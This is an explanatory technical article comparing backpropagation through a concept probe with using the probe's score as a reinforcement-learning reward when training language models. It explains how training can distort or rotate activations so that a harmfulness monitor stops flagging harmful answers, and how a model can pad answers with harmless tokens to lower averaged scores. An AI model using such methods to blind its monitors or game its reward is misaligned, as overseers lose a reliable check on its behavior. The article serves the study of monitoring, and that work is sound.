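# Backpropagating through a concept readout versus using its score as a reinforcement-learning reward

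## What a concept readout is and the two ways to train on it

A concept readout is a small function that takes the internal state of a neural network and returns one number, an estimate of how strongly some concept is present there. The concept might be "this text is harmful" or "this claim is false". Researchers first built readouts to observe networks, but more recently some have started to train networks on them, penalizing a model when the readout finds an unwanted concept. Training can either backpropagate the penalty through the readout into the network, or use the readout's score as a reinforcement-learning reward without passing a gradient through the readout. This choice affects whether training changes what the model writes or only the readout's score.

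### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which each layer revises. The encoder f_θ is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training changes. The encoder maps an input x to the activation z = f_θ(x), a vector with thousands of entries in a typical chatbot.

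The simplest common readout is a linear probe, q(z) = v·z + b. It multiplies each entry of z by the matching entry of v, sums the products and adds a constant b. The vector v is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far z lies along it. A score above zero means the probe classifies the concept as present.

The idea comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared their probes to thermometers and took care that the measurement never influenced the model, a precaution that training on a probe abandons.

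In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, Libon and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores a chatbot's answers for harmful content. They took 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled chatbot answers, ran them through the model, and recorded the activation at every answer token at one layer. Each token was given the label of its whole answer, so even a "the" in a harmful answer counted as a harmful example. They then fitted v and b so that tokens from harmful answers score above zero and tokens from benign answers below. The probe scores each token for harmfulness as the chatbot writes.

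An even simpler way to get v, which needs no fitting, is to subtract the mean activation of the benign examples from the mean activation of the harmful ones. This is the difference of means, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it in *The Geometry of Truth* to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and turned it into a probe by passing v·z through the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability.

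The difference of means and a fitted classifier can disagree about v. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property of the statements varies along another direction that partly overlaps with it. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, tilts the probe away from the overlapping property because this separates the training examples by a wider margin. The tilted probe may classify very well, but it no longer points along truth. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, likewise distinguish the direction that best detects a concept from the direction along which activations move when the concept changes. The difference hardly matters when the probe is only used to measure the concept, but it does matter when training pushes activations along v.

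In a toy example with two-number activations, harmful answers average (3, 1) and benign answers average (1, 1). The difference of means is v = (2, 0), and b = −4 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. The average harmful answer scores 2 and the average benign answer scores −2.

### Why anyone would train on such a score

In ordinary safety training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and training favors the ones that rate well. Libon and colleagues object that this rewards answers that look aligned, and that a capable model may learn to produce them during training without acquiring the behavior its developers wanted. An objective defined on the model's internals might be harder to satisfy superficially, or it might be easier, and the dispute is largely about which is true.

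The other motive is cost. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked on hallucinations, the false claims that language models state with confidence. A unit test can check a program instantly, but checking a claim about a historical figure's life requires looking it up. They estimated that using a large model with web search as the grader for the first 300 steps of their training run would have cost about $344,000. Scoring with probes cost them about $3,800. The expensive grader labels a limited set of examples once, and the probe learns to predict those labels from the activations. This can work because networks often track a property internally that they fail to report when asked. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same approach to make rubric grading cheaper. A probe on a "frozen" language model, one that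 is not trained further, estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion, and those probabilities supply the reward. The labels for that probe came from 500 responses and cost under three dollars.

One objection to training on a probe is that people who audit models would like to use probes as an independent check on the finished product, and a probe used in training is no longer independent. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the blog post that accompanied the hallucination paper, describes the common concern that a model will learn to change its representations without changing its behavior. Goodfire is the interpretability company behind both that paper and the work of Fel and colleagues, and it sells a platform for this kind of model design, so it has a stake in whether the concern is justified. Still, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, grants in Goodfire's *Intentionally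 designing the future of AI* that naive backpropagation through a probe does have this problem. He proposes computing the probe's score on a frozen copy of the model and using that score as a reward instead.

### The direct route: differentiate the score

Training a network normally means computing a loss, which measures how badly the network did, and using backpropagation to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. In the direct route, the probe's score becomes part of the loss.

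Libon and colleagues do it like this. At each step they give the chatbot a batch of prompts, some harmful and some benign, and let it write its answers. They take the activation at every answer token and compute q(z). The loss for a token is max(0, 1 + q(z)), which is zero once the score has dropped to −1 or lower and grows in proportion to the score above that. Backpropagation then runs from the loss through the probe into z, and from z down through the encoder into θ. The probe's own v and b stay fixed during the update, and only the model moves. (Strictly, what moves is a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, a cheap substitute for adjusting the full network.)

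A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on benign exchanges close to those of the original model. Without this term or a similar one, little would stop the update from damaging the model's other abilities while lowering the score. The loss also penalizes harmful-looking activations without specifying what should replace them or what a good answer to a harmful request would be. Libon and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

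### The reward route: use the score as a number

This method uses reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, or in longer tasks carries out a sequence of actions, by sampling one token at a time from its predicted probabilities. Each sampled answer or sequence of actions is called a rollout. Each rollout is scored with a single number, the reward, for how good it was, and training makes rollouts with high rewards more likely.

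The standard way to do this is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model being trained. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to the same harmful request, and the probe scores them 2, 1, −1 and −2 for harmfulness. The reward is minus the score, so the rewards are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their average, 0, is the baseline. The update raises the log-probability of the two answers above the baseline, twice as strongly for the answer with reward 2 as for the answer with reward 1, and lowers the log-probability of the two below it. This makes the chatbot somewhat more likely to write answers like the safer ones. If the task has its own reward, the training code subtracts the probe's score from it, multiplied by a strength λ. Fel and colleagues use both versions, with a probe penalty in a puzzle task and the probe score as the entire reward in a harmfulness task.

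Training can also encourage a desirable concept, with the sign reversed. Prasad and colleagues first use probes to flag a claim that is probably false. They then ask the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and sample its reply. One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections, each estimating the probability that the reply actually dealt with the false claim. The reward is that probability multiplied by two grades, one for legibility and one for staying on topic.

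This differs from the direct route because the score is detached, an operation also called stop-gradient. Software for training networks records how it computed each number so that backpropagation can retrace the steps. Detaching a number deletes that record but keeps the value. The harmfulness score is still 2 and still pushes the first answer's probability down, but the update gets no information about which change in the activations would have made the score 1. Alain and Bengio used the same operation in 2016 to prevent the training of their probes from changing their networks.

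Detaching a score doesn't freeze the model that produces it, so a detached score can still come from the model being trained. As Fel and colleagues emphasize, that model's encoder changes after every update, and the same text may later get a different score. If the activations come from a frozen copy instead, a text keeps its score as long as the probe stays the same. Both arrangements belong to the reward route, because the gradient doesn't run through the score in either. With either route, researchers can also choose whether to refit the probe during training. An experiment that changes several of these choices at once can't isolate the gradient's effect.

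### Two ways for the score to fall

Suppose training has lowered the harmfulness score on the chatbot's answers from 2 to −2, as intended. Two different changes could explain the drop.

The chatbot may be writing different text. It used to give instructions for something dangerous, and now it declines or talks about something harmless. The probe returns a lower score because the answer is less harmful.

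Or the chatbot may write the same text while the encoder represents it differently. In the toy example, the activation of a harmful answer has moved from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The probe uses only the first number, so it returns −2, the same score as for a benign answer. This is representation distortion, in which the score for the same text changes but the behavior it was meant to measure remains. Fel and colleagues call it circumvention. They avoid "obfuscation", the term used in older papers, because it suggests an intent to conceal, which they would rather not attribute to backpropagation.

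A single training run can produce both, and researchers can't tell them apart from the training score alone. They therefore measure behavior and representation separately.

Measuring behavior requires a judge that is independent of the probe. Libon et al. and Fel et al. both use StrongREJECT, in which another language model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gives with a harmful request. The requests come from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful prompts. Both groups also test general abilities such as mathematics and instruction-following, because a model that outputs gibberish would also be graded harmless. Fel et al. also count how many safe requests the model still answers, since a model that refuses everything would get the best possible grade. Their puzzle task needs no judge, because the misbehavior is opening a forbidden file and they can count how often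 the model does it.

To see how training changes the representation, Fel and colleagues keep the text fixed. They run the same 1,000 labelled answers, none of which were used to fit the probe, through the model at successive stages of training and apply different probes to the activations.

- The **original probe**, fitted before training and applied unchanged, shows whether the old instrument still works. In the toy example it fails: harmful answers at (1, 3) and benign ones at (1, 1) both score −2.
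- A **refitted linear probe** shows whether any straight-line readout at that layer would work. In the toy example one does. The new difference of means is (0, 2), and it separates the groups as well as the old one did. The concept has moved to another direction.
- A **refitted nonlinear probe**, usually a very small neural network, can find encodings that no linear probe can. Suppose half the harmful answers had gone to (1, 3) and the other half to (1, −1). Their mean is (1, 1), exactly where the benign answers sit, and no straight line separates the two groups. A curved boundary does so easily.

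If all three fail, the concept may be gone from that layer, although it could survive at another layer or in a form that the chosen nonlinear probe can't detect. Even if a refit succeeds, the original probe still doesn't work. Someone monitoring a deployed model with a probe fitted earlier has to suspect that it has stopped working before they think to fit a new one.

A probe is usually judged by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three harmful answers score 2, 1 and −1, and two benign answers score 0 and −2, the harmful answer scores higher in five of the six harmful–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank harmful answers below benign ones.

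AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If training lowered all five of those scores by 3, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but an alarm set to go off above zero would no longer go off for any of them. A good AUROC for the original probe therefore means that its scores still separate harmful from benign examples, but it doesn't show whether the old threshold still works.

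With these measurements, we can compare letting the gradient run through the score with detaching it, using the same model, probe and prompts. The question is which choice gives the optimizer a more direct way to change the representation instead of the behavior, and whether that difference lasts through long enough training.

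## The two terms in the gradient of a readout's score

Suppose training minimizes the average harmfulness score of the chatbot's own answers. The weights θ affect this average in two ways. They determine how likely each answer is, and they determine the activation that the probe scores once the chatbot has written the answer. The gradient has one term for each effect, and detaching the score removes the second term.

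### The derivation

Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with text y, and z_θ(x,y) for the activation when the encoder processes both. With one score per answer, the expected score is a sum over all possible answers:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · q(z_θ(x,y))

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ_y q(z_θ(x,y)) · ∇π_θ(y|x) + Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇q(z_θ(x,y))

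The second sum is already an average over sampled answers. The first becomes one with the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π:

∇J = E[ q · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] + E[ ∇_θ q(z_θ(x,y)) ]

Here E is the average over answers that the model samples.

The first term is the same policy gradient that results from using the score as a reinforcement-learning reward. It changes which answers the model writes, and the score appears in it only as a multiplier.

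The second term measures how a fixed answer's score changes with the weights. For a linear probe it equals v · ∂z/∂θ, so descending it moves the answer's activation z against v. Unlike the policy gradient, which reaches every layer, this term reaches only the layers up to the one the probe reads, because later layers don't affect z for a given text.

The formula is older than this use of probes. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derived it for any computation that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps. The first term, they point out, needs only the values of the cost, and it remains valid when the cost is discontinuous or the sampled variable is discrete. The second needs the cost's derivative. (They call the first the "score function" term, after the statisticians' name for ∇log π, which has nothing to do with a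 probe's score.)

Subtracting a constant baseline from q leaves the first term unchanged on average, because probabilities sum to one and ∇log π therefore averages to zero. It has no effect on the second term. Suppose four sampled answers all score 2 for harmfulness. With their mean as the baseline, the first term, the policy gradient, is zero for that batch because no answer is better than the others, but the second term still pushes all four scores down.

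### What the training code computes

Training software differentiates a loss, so the practical matter is which loss produces which term. Schulman and colleagues give a surrogate loss that produces both. For one sampled answer it is

sg(q) · log π_θ(y|x) + q(z_θ(x,y))

where sg stands for the stop-gradient. The reward route keeps only the first part of this loss. Code that samples some answers and then backpropagates their probe scores keeps only the second part, since the software treats the sampled words as constants.

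That makes it slightly ambiguous which terms the direct route includes. Fel and colleagues write that attaching the score keeps both terms, and they cite the method of Libon and colleagues as the example. But that method applies a loss to the activations of answers the model has already written, and backpropagating that loss produces only the second term. No part of the loss directly makes low-scoring answers more likely, although the objective can appear to cover behavior because the answers change from step to step as the model changes. In the puzzle task of Fel and colleagues, both terms act because the score is part of a reinforcement-learning reward and the gradient also runs through the score.

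The first term is easy to leave out by mistake. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this error in several open-source projects, in the penalty meant to keep a trained model close to a reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A simple estimate of it from one sampled answer y is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Differentiating this estimate directly gives ∇log π(y), which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. In their small tabular test, the divergence rose during training that was supposed to reduce it.

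The same omission is harder to notice with a probe, because the second term usually doesn't average to zero. The score therefore falls as intended, and the loss curve looks normal.

The gradient of a penalty on fixed text has only the second term, even in theory. If the training set is a stored collection of harmful answers, the weights don't affect which answers it contains, so the gradient can only change how the network represents them. Any change in what the model writes later is a side effect of the changed representations.

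### Scores at every token, and scores from a frozen copy

Fel and colleagues write the same gradient for an answer with a score at every token. They turn each score into a cost with a function ρ, discount later tokens by a factor γ and add up the costs. In the policy-gradient term, this total multiplies the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability. In the other term, the slope of ρ multiplies the gradient of each token's score. With the loss of Libon and colleagues, that slope is zero for a token whose score is already below −1, so the token contributes nothing to this second term.

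A token can't affect the scores of earlier tokens, so its update can leave those scores out. In their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues therefore weight each token by the discounted scores from that token onward. Leaving out the later scores would be an error, because a harmless-looking word such as "Sure" can make a harmful continuation much more likely, and an update based only on the word's own score would miss this. Tang and Munos describe the equivalent error for KL penalties computed token by token.

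The formula of Fel and colleagues also allows a different model to compute the score. If a frozen copy computes it, the score of a given text doesn't depend on θ, so the second term is zero and the policy gradient is the complete gradient of J. If the model being trained computes the score and the score is detached, the second term isn't zero, but the update leaves it out and so follows only part of the gradient of J. Even a very small step then isn't guaranteed to lower J, because the weight change that makes harmful answers rarer may also raise the scores of the answers that remain.

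### A worked example

In this example, a model can give either a harmful or a safe answer to one prompt. It gives the harmful answer with probability p = σ(b), where σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) is the logistic function. The probe returns a score of a on the harmful answer and 0 on the safe one, so the expected score is J = p·a. The parameter b stands for behavior and a for representation.

The policy-gradient term is ∂J/∂b = a·p(1 − p), and the direct term is ∂J/∂a = p. With a learning rate of 1, each step subtracts the first from b and the second from a. If b starts at 0 and a at 2, the model gives the harmful answer half the time (p = 0.5). The policy-gradient term is then 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the first step lowers b to −0.5 and p to 0.378. The direct term is also 0.5, so the same step lowers a to 1.5.

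Using the score as a reward applies only the first of these updates, while training on fixed text, where half of the answers are always harmful, applies only the second.

| Steps | Reward route: p | Reward route: a | Both terms: p | Both terms: a | Fixed text: p | Fixed text: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 2 | 0.378 | 1.500 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
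| 2 | 0.275 | 2 | 0.299 | 1.122 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.572 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 0.087 | 2 | 0.194 | −0.057 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

After seven steps of training with the score as a reward, the model gives the harmful answer about 9% of the time, down from 50%, and the probe still scores that answer 2. With both terms, the model still gives the harmful answer 19% of the time, and the probe no longer distinguishes it from the safe one. Training on fixed text brings the score to zero in four steps, but the model gives the harmful answer as often as it did at the start.

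Ranking these runs by average score reverses the order. The score ends at 0.17 for the reward route, −0.01 with both terms and −0.75 on fixed text, so someone choosing by the training objective alone would pick the run in which behavior hasn't changed.

The run with both terms does worse on behavior than the reward route because the direct term reduces a, and the policy gradient's push on b is proportional to a. As a shrinks, the push weakens. Once a is negative, the push reverses, because the harmful answer now scores lower than the safe one. p starts to rise at the eighth step and reaches about 0.59 by the sixteenth, higher than where it began.

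This is an extreme case, because a and b are separate parameters. In a real network the same weights affect both, and an update that lowers the score of a harmful answer also changes the input to every later layer, which may well make the model less likely to write it. The example also assumes that a moves as easily as b. If the learning rate for a were 0.1, seven steps with both terms would give p ≈ 0.092 and a ≈ 1.82, almost the same as the reward route. So the derivation doesn't tell us how much damage the direct term does to a real probe. (It can be considerable: Fel and colleagues measured a large drop in the original probe's accuracy when they let the gradient through.)

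### Changing the representation without changing the text

A more general argument doesn't require separate parameters. If a small change to the weights in a direction u leaves the probability of every possible answer the same, then log π doesn't change along u for any answer, so ∇log π has no component along u. The policy gradient is a weighted sum of such gradients, so it has no component along u either, whatever the rewards are. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) states the general rule that if a function doesn't change under a continuous transformation of the weights, its gradient is perpendicular to the direction of that transformation.

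The direct term, by contrast, has a component along u whenever the weight change alters the average score. We still need to show that some weight changes alter the score without changing the text.

Rotations do this in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Each layer reads a shared vector h, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to h. The probes discussed here also read h. A rotation matrix Q has a transpose Qᵀ that undoes the rotation. If we multiply every matrix that writes to h by Q, and every matrix that reads from h by Qᵀ on its input side, the model's output stays exactly the same. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this.

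*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the algebra for one block, F(h) = W_out·σ(W_in·h), where σ now stands for whatever nonlinear function the block applies:

- The rotated block receives Qh instead of h. Its input matrix is W_in·Qᵀ, and W_in·Qᵀ·Qh = W_in·h. The nonlinear function therefore gets the same numbers as before.
- The output matrix is Q·W_out, so the block adds Q·F(h) to the stream. The new stream is Qh + Q·F(h) = Q(h + F(h)), the old stream rotated.

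This repeats through every layer, and then the output head, which turns h into word probabilities, undoes the rotation. The network also normalizes h between layers. RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Mistral models, divides h by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. RMSNorm's learned scale for each entry breaks the symmetry unless it is first merged into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out one direction in the space. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the exact symmetry then holds only for rotations that map this direction to itself or its opposite. The symmetry also fails in models that normalize a block's output, with a learned scale for each entry, before adding it to the stream.

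The probe isn't part of the network, so v doesn't rotate with the activations. The probe used to compute v·h and now computes v·Qh. In the two-number example from the previous section, the average harmful answer has activation (3, 1), the average benign answer has (1, 1), and the probe is v = (2, 0) with b = −4. A quarter turn takes the harmful activation to (−1, 3) and the benign one to (−1, 1). Both now score −6, although the chatbot writes exactly what it wrote before, including the harmful answers. A turn of 33 degrees would be enough to lower the harmful answer's score from 2 to just below the probe's threshold of zero.

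A very small turn moves the harmful activation in the direction (−1, 3), so the score changes at a rate of v·(−1, 3) = −2 per radian. The direct term includes this slope. The policy gradient's slope along the same turn is exactly zero for every sampled answer, even if the probe supplies the reward.

The direct term acts only on the layers up to the probe, so on its own it would rotate part of the encoder and disturb the text. A full rotation also needs the later layers to undo the rotation. Training normally includes something that penalizes such a disturbance, such as a task reward or the term Libon and colleagues use to hold the model's predictions on benign exchanges in place, and this favors later layers that compensate. In one sense, the direct route has more leverage over the representation. If we remove from each gradient every part that would change the text, nothing remains of the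 policy gradient, while the direct term generally still includes a change that lowers the score.

A probe refitted after every update would follow the rotation, so the rotation would lower its score only briefly. Refitting would protect the training signal but not the original probe.

### Limits of the argument

The argument concerns the direction of a single update under plain gradient descent. It doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning would eventually reach the same optimum, and several features of real training weaken the argument.

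Most weights affect both the text and the representation. Rotations of a d-dimensional stream, which can change the activations without changing the text, give d(d − 1)/2 independent directions in weight space. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on harmfulness. Both have d = 4,096, which gives about 8.4 million directions, or roughly a tenth of a percent of the number of weights. Almost any other weight change alters the text and the activations together, so the policy gradient constantly moves the activations. But it lacks the slope that would show which of these movements lower the score of a given text.

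Fel and colleagues also trained these models with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. An exact rotation has to be the same at every layer, from the table that turns tokens into vectors to the output head. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes that changing the rotation partway through would require an extra matrix on the residual path. Adapters usually leave the table and the output head unchanged, in which case they can't produce an exact rotation. The general rule still applies to any direction in which the adapter can change the weights without changing the text, but the rotation no longer proves that such a direction exists. Directions that approximately preserve the text seem likely to exist, since a weight change only has to preserve it on prompts that the model receives.

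Training also takes finite steps, and Kunin and colleagues show the effect of this for a simpler symmetry. If a network normalizes a neuron's output, the length of that neuron's weight vector doesn't affect the network's output, and the gradient g is perpendicular to the vector. With infinitely small steps, the length would stay constant. But a finite step with learning rate η adds η²|g|² to the squared length, by Pythagoras, so the vector slowly grows. Their predictions of this kind of drift matched measurements on VGG-16, an image-recognition network.

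With rotations, small steps don't remove the problem either. A falling cat can turn itself over with zero angular momentum by bending its body through a sequence of shapes. Similarly, weights can end up rotated after a sequence of other changes, even if they never move along a rotation. But if a frozen copy supplies the reward, the probe affects training only through the rewards for text, so training doesn't push the activations to turn in a direction that defeats the probe.

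The choice of optimizer matters more in practice. Most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. On the first step, this almost reduces the gradient to the signs of its entries. Suppose the text-preserving direction is (1, 2) and the gradient is (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The signs of the gradient are (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (1, 2). Adam's update therefore has a component along the text-preserving direction, even though the gradient has none.

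*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that rotating the whole weight space and the starting point rotates the path of plain gradient descent in the same way. This isn't true of Adam. Singh (2026) tested this in transformers in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. An attention head uses its query and key weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both in a matching way leaves the model's function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such a rotation. The two models in each pair were indistinguishable under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end their query–key products differed by 56%. LoRA adapters, which are also products of two matrices, behaved the same way.

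These rotations happen inside a head or an adapter and don't change the residual stream, so the experiments don't directly test the effect on a probe. But they make it hard to trust the exact version of the invariance argument in a run that uses Adam. Singh's comparison also includes a version with a single adaptive rate shared by all weights, which could serve as a control because it keeps the rotated pairs together. Adam's added effect depends on the arbitrary axes in which the software stores the weights. This effect can damage a probe by accident, but it doesn't supply the slope of the probe's score that the direct term follows.

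Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, often breaks such symmetries. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) makes the general point that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the learning process. In the normalized neuron above, decay shortens a weight vector whose length has no effect on the output. A pure rotation is an exception because it leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so ordinary weight decay has no component along it. But if the network keeps RMSNorm's learned scales separate, the compensating change in the next matrix involves some stretching as well as rotation, and decay favors some of the equivalent versions of the network over others.

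## What a scalar reward changes, and how the representation can still move

Reinforcement learning on language models usually samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. GRPO, which Fel and colleagues used for their puzzle task, is a popular method of this kind. It uses only the differences between scores, so some changes to the representation that would lower a direct loss bring no reward. Activations still change during this training, and the model can also learn to write text that scores well while its behavior stays bad.

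### One update with four answers

Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to a harmful request, and the probe gives them harmfulness scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The rewards are minus the scores: −3, −1, 0 and 0. Their mean is −1, and subtracting it leaves −2, 0, 1 and 1, which are known as the advantages. The training code then computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, g₁ to g₄, and moves the weights along

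(−2g₁ + 0g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

This makes the first answer less likely and the last two more likely. The second answer has no effect because its reward was exactly average.

Now suppose a change in the encoder had added the same vector to every activation and lowered all four scores by 5.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Score after the shift | Advantage after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
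| 2 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 1 |

The group comparison gives the same advantages before and after the shift, so the update is the same and the shift is not rewarded. With the loss of Libon and colleagues, max(0, 1 + q), the shift lowers the four answers' average loss from 2 to 0, so backpropagating that loss pushes the encoder toward the shift.

Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, so halving every score doesn't change the advantages either. In their puzzle task, Fel and colleagues take the highest probe score in each rollout, subtract the mean over a group of 32 rollouts and divide by the standard deviation. But with this division, a group with scores of 0.01, 0 and 0 gets advantages as large as a group with scores of 3, 0 and 0, so noise in the probe can drive the update when all the answers are about equally good. Fel and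 colleagues' penalty is weaker in groups where the task reward varies little, and it vanishes where all 32 rollouts earn the same task reward.

A change in the encoder affects the update only if it changes some answers' scores relative to the others. If the first answer's score fell from 3 to 0 and the other scores stayed the same, its advantage would rise from −2 to 0.25, and training would start to favor that harmful answer. Even then, nothing in the update would push its score lower.

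### How activations move anyway

The same weights produce the wording and the activations, so training on one moves the other. Suppose later layers compute the score of a harmful next word as u·z, where z is the activation and u is some direction. Making the word less likely moves z against u. If z moves a small distance ε, the probe's score changes by −ε·|v|·cos(φ), where φ is the angle between u and the probe direction v. Backpropagating through the probe moves z against v itself, so the same distance changes the probe's score by the full −ε·|v|. With the reward, the change is half as large when φ is 60 degrees and zero when φ is 90 degrees.

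The side effect can also go in the opposite direction. If a chatbot refuses because it has recognized a request as harmful, training it to refuse more often could strengthen the internal signal of harm. In a real network, u varies from word to word and the later layers aren't linear, so it's hard to predict the size or even the sign of the side effect.

Activations also drift during reinforcement learning that involves no probe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few integers to reach a target. A program that checked the arithmetic supplied the reward. Before and after training, they fitted a linear probe to predict from the activation at the end of the model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct. On held-out problems,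 correctness became easier to read at that position, where the AUROC rose from 0.904 to 0.980, but slightly harder to read at words where the model expressed confidence, such as "verified", where the AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.852.

Drift is even easier to see in runs scored by a frozen copy, because it can't affect the reward. Fel and colleagues rewarded Mistral-7B for low harmfulness scores from a frozen copy, then recomputed the difference of means on the trained model and found that it had rotated by about 50 degrees. Most of the rotation was near or above the probe's layer, with little below layer 12.

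The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 in training without a harm penalty. The toy example shows how this can happen. If harmful answers move from (3, 1) to (3, 3.4) and benign ones stay at (1, 1), the difference of means rotates by 50 degrees, from (2, 0) to (2, 2.4). The original probe uses only the first number, so it still returns 2 and −2. The angle of the refitted direction is therefore a poor measure of whether the original probe works.

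The model's own earlier words change its later activations too. A language model computes the activation at each token from everything before it, so a dangerous instruction that follows a paragraph of warnings has a different activation from the same instruction alone. This happens without any change to the weights, so it affects a frozen copy just as much. Because the difference is between texts, the group comparison can reward it.

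If the training code averages the token scores, the model can lower the result by adding harmless tokens. For example, ten harmful tokens that each score 2 have an average score of 2. Adding thirty harmless tokens that each score −2 lowers the average to −1, although the harmful instructions are still there. The maximum stays at 2. Fel and colleagues used the maximum in the puzzle task.

Researchers can run the same text through the original and trained models to find out whether a change in score came from the wording or the weights. A student in the same Stanford course did this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to stop deferring to users' mistaken beliefs. The training penalized deference, as graded by another language model, but the activations still moved toward a direction associated with sycophancy. On the trained model's answers, the average projection onto that direction was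 0.32 higher than before when the original model processed the text, and 0.29 higher when the trained model did. So nearly all of the change came from what the model wrote.

### Reducing hallucinations with a frozen copy

The best-known success in using a probe's score as a reward is Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucination. They started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chatbot from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. They used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. The probes use attention to combine activations from many tokens, so they are more flexible than the linear probes discussed so far, though still tiny compared with a language model.

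Two further probes score how Gemma handles each flagged claim, and during training they run on the activations of the frozen original model. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, and a model could get reward by retracting everything, so the researchers added a constraint that kept the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40. Training ran for 360 steps.

The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, depends on both the trained model and the use of probes while it answers. The probes monitor the answer as Gemma writes it. For each flagged claim, Gemma generates 32 candidate responses, the probes help select one, and the system inserts it into the running answer.

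| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Untrained model, with monitoring and inserted corrections | about 31% |
| Trained model, with monitoring and corrections kept outside the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model, with monitoring, inserted corrections and best of 32 | 58% |

Much of the benefit comes from inserting the corrections. After Gemma corrects an early mistake, it is less likely to build further claims on that mistake, and it seems to become more cautious in general. This effect accounts for 35 of the 58 points, and even the untrained model benefits greatly from it. The corrections and retractions themselves account for another 13 points.

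The 10% drop in new hallucinations for the model alone is a side effect, because the reward never scored Gemma's original claims, only what Gemma did after the monitor had flagged one. The drop also doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time.

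In the full system, the monitor caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and Gemma failed to handle 42% of those properly. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its consistent mistakes could be counted as successes. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to guard against this.

They also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, which shows that the ordinary drift of 360 training steps hadn't ruined the probes. However, they ran only one seed, and the check only tests how well the probes rank responses. A fixed threshold might no longer work.

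In their blog post, Prasad and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't show this, because a frozen copy did the scoring, so a change in the trained model's representation earned no reward unless it also changed the text. The run did test whether Gemma would learn to write bad corrections that the probes scored highly, and within 360 steps this wasn't a serious problem. They are more careful in the paper, where they grant that further optimization might change the result.

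Selecting among more samples also puts pressure on the probes. Prasad and colleagues drew up to 256 responses per hallucination from the untrained model and used the probes to choose the best one. Success, as graded by Gemini, kept rising up to 256 samples, where selecting with the probes beat selecting with Gemma's own written judgments by nearly 15 percentage points. If the probes had given very high scores to a few bad responses, a larger pool should eventually have included them and made the results worse.

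### When training finds the probe's mistakes

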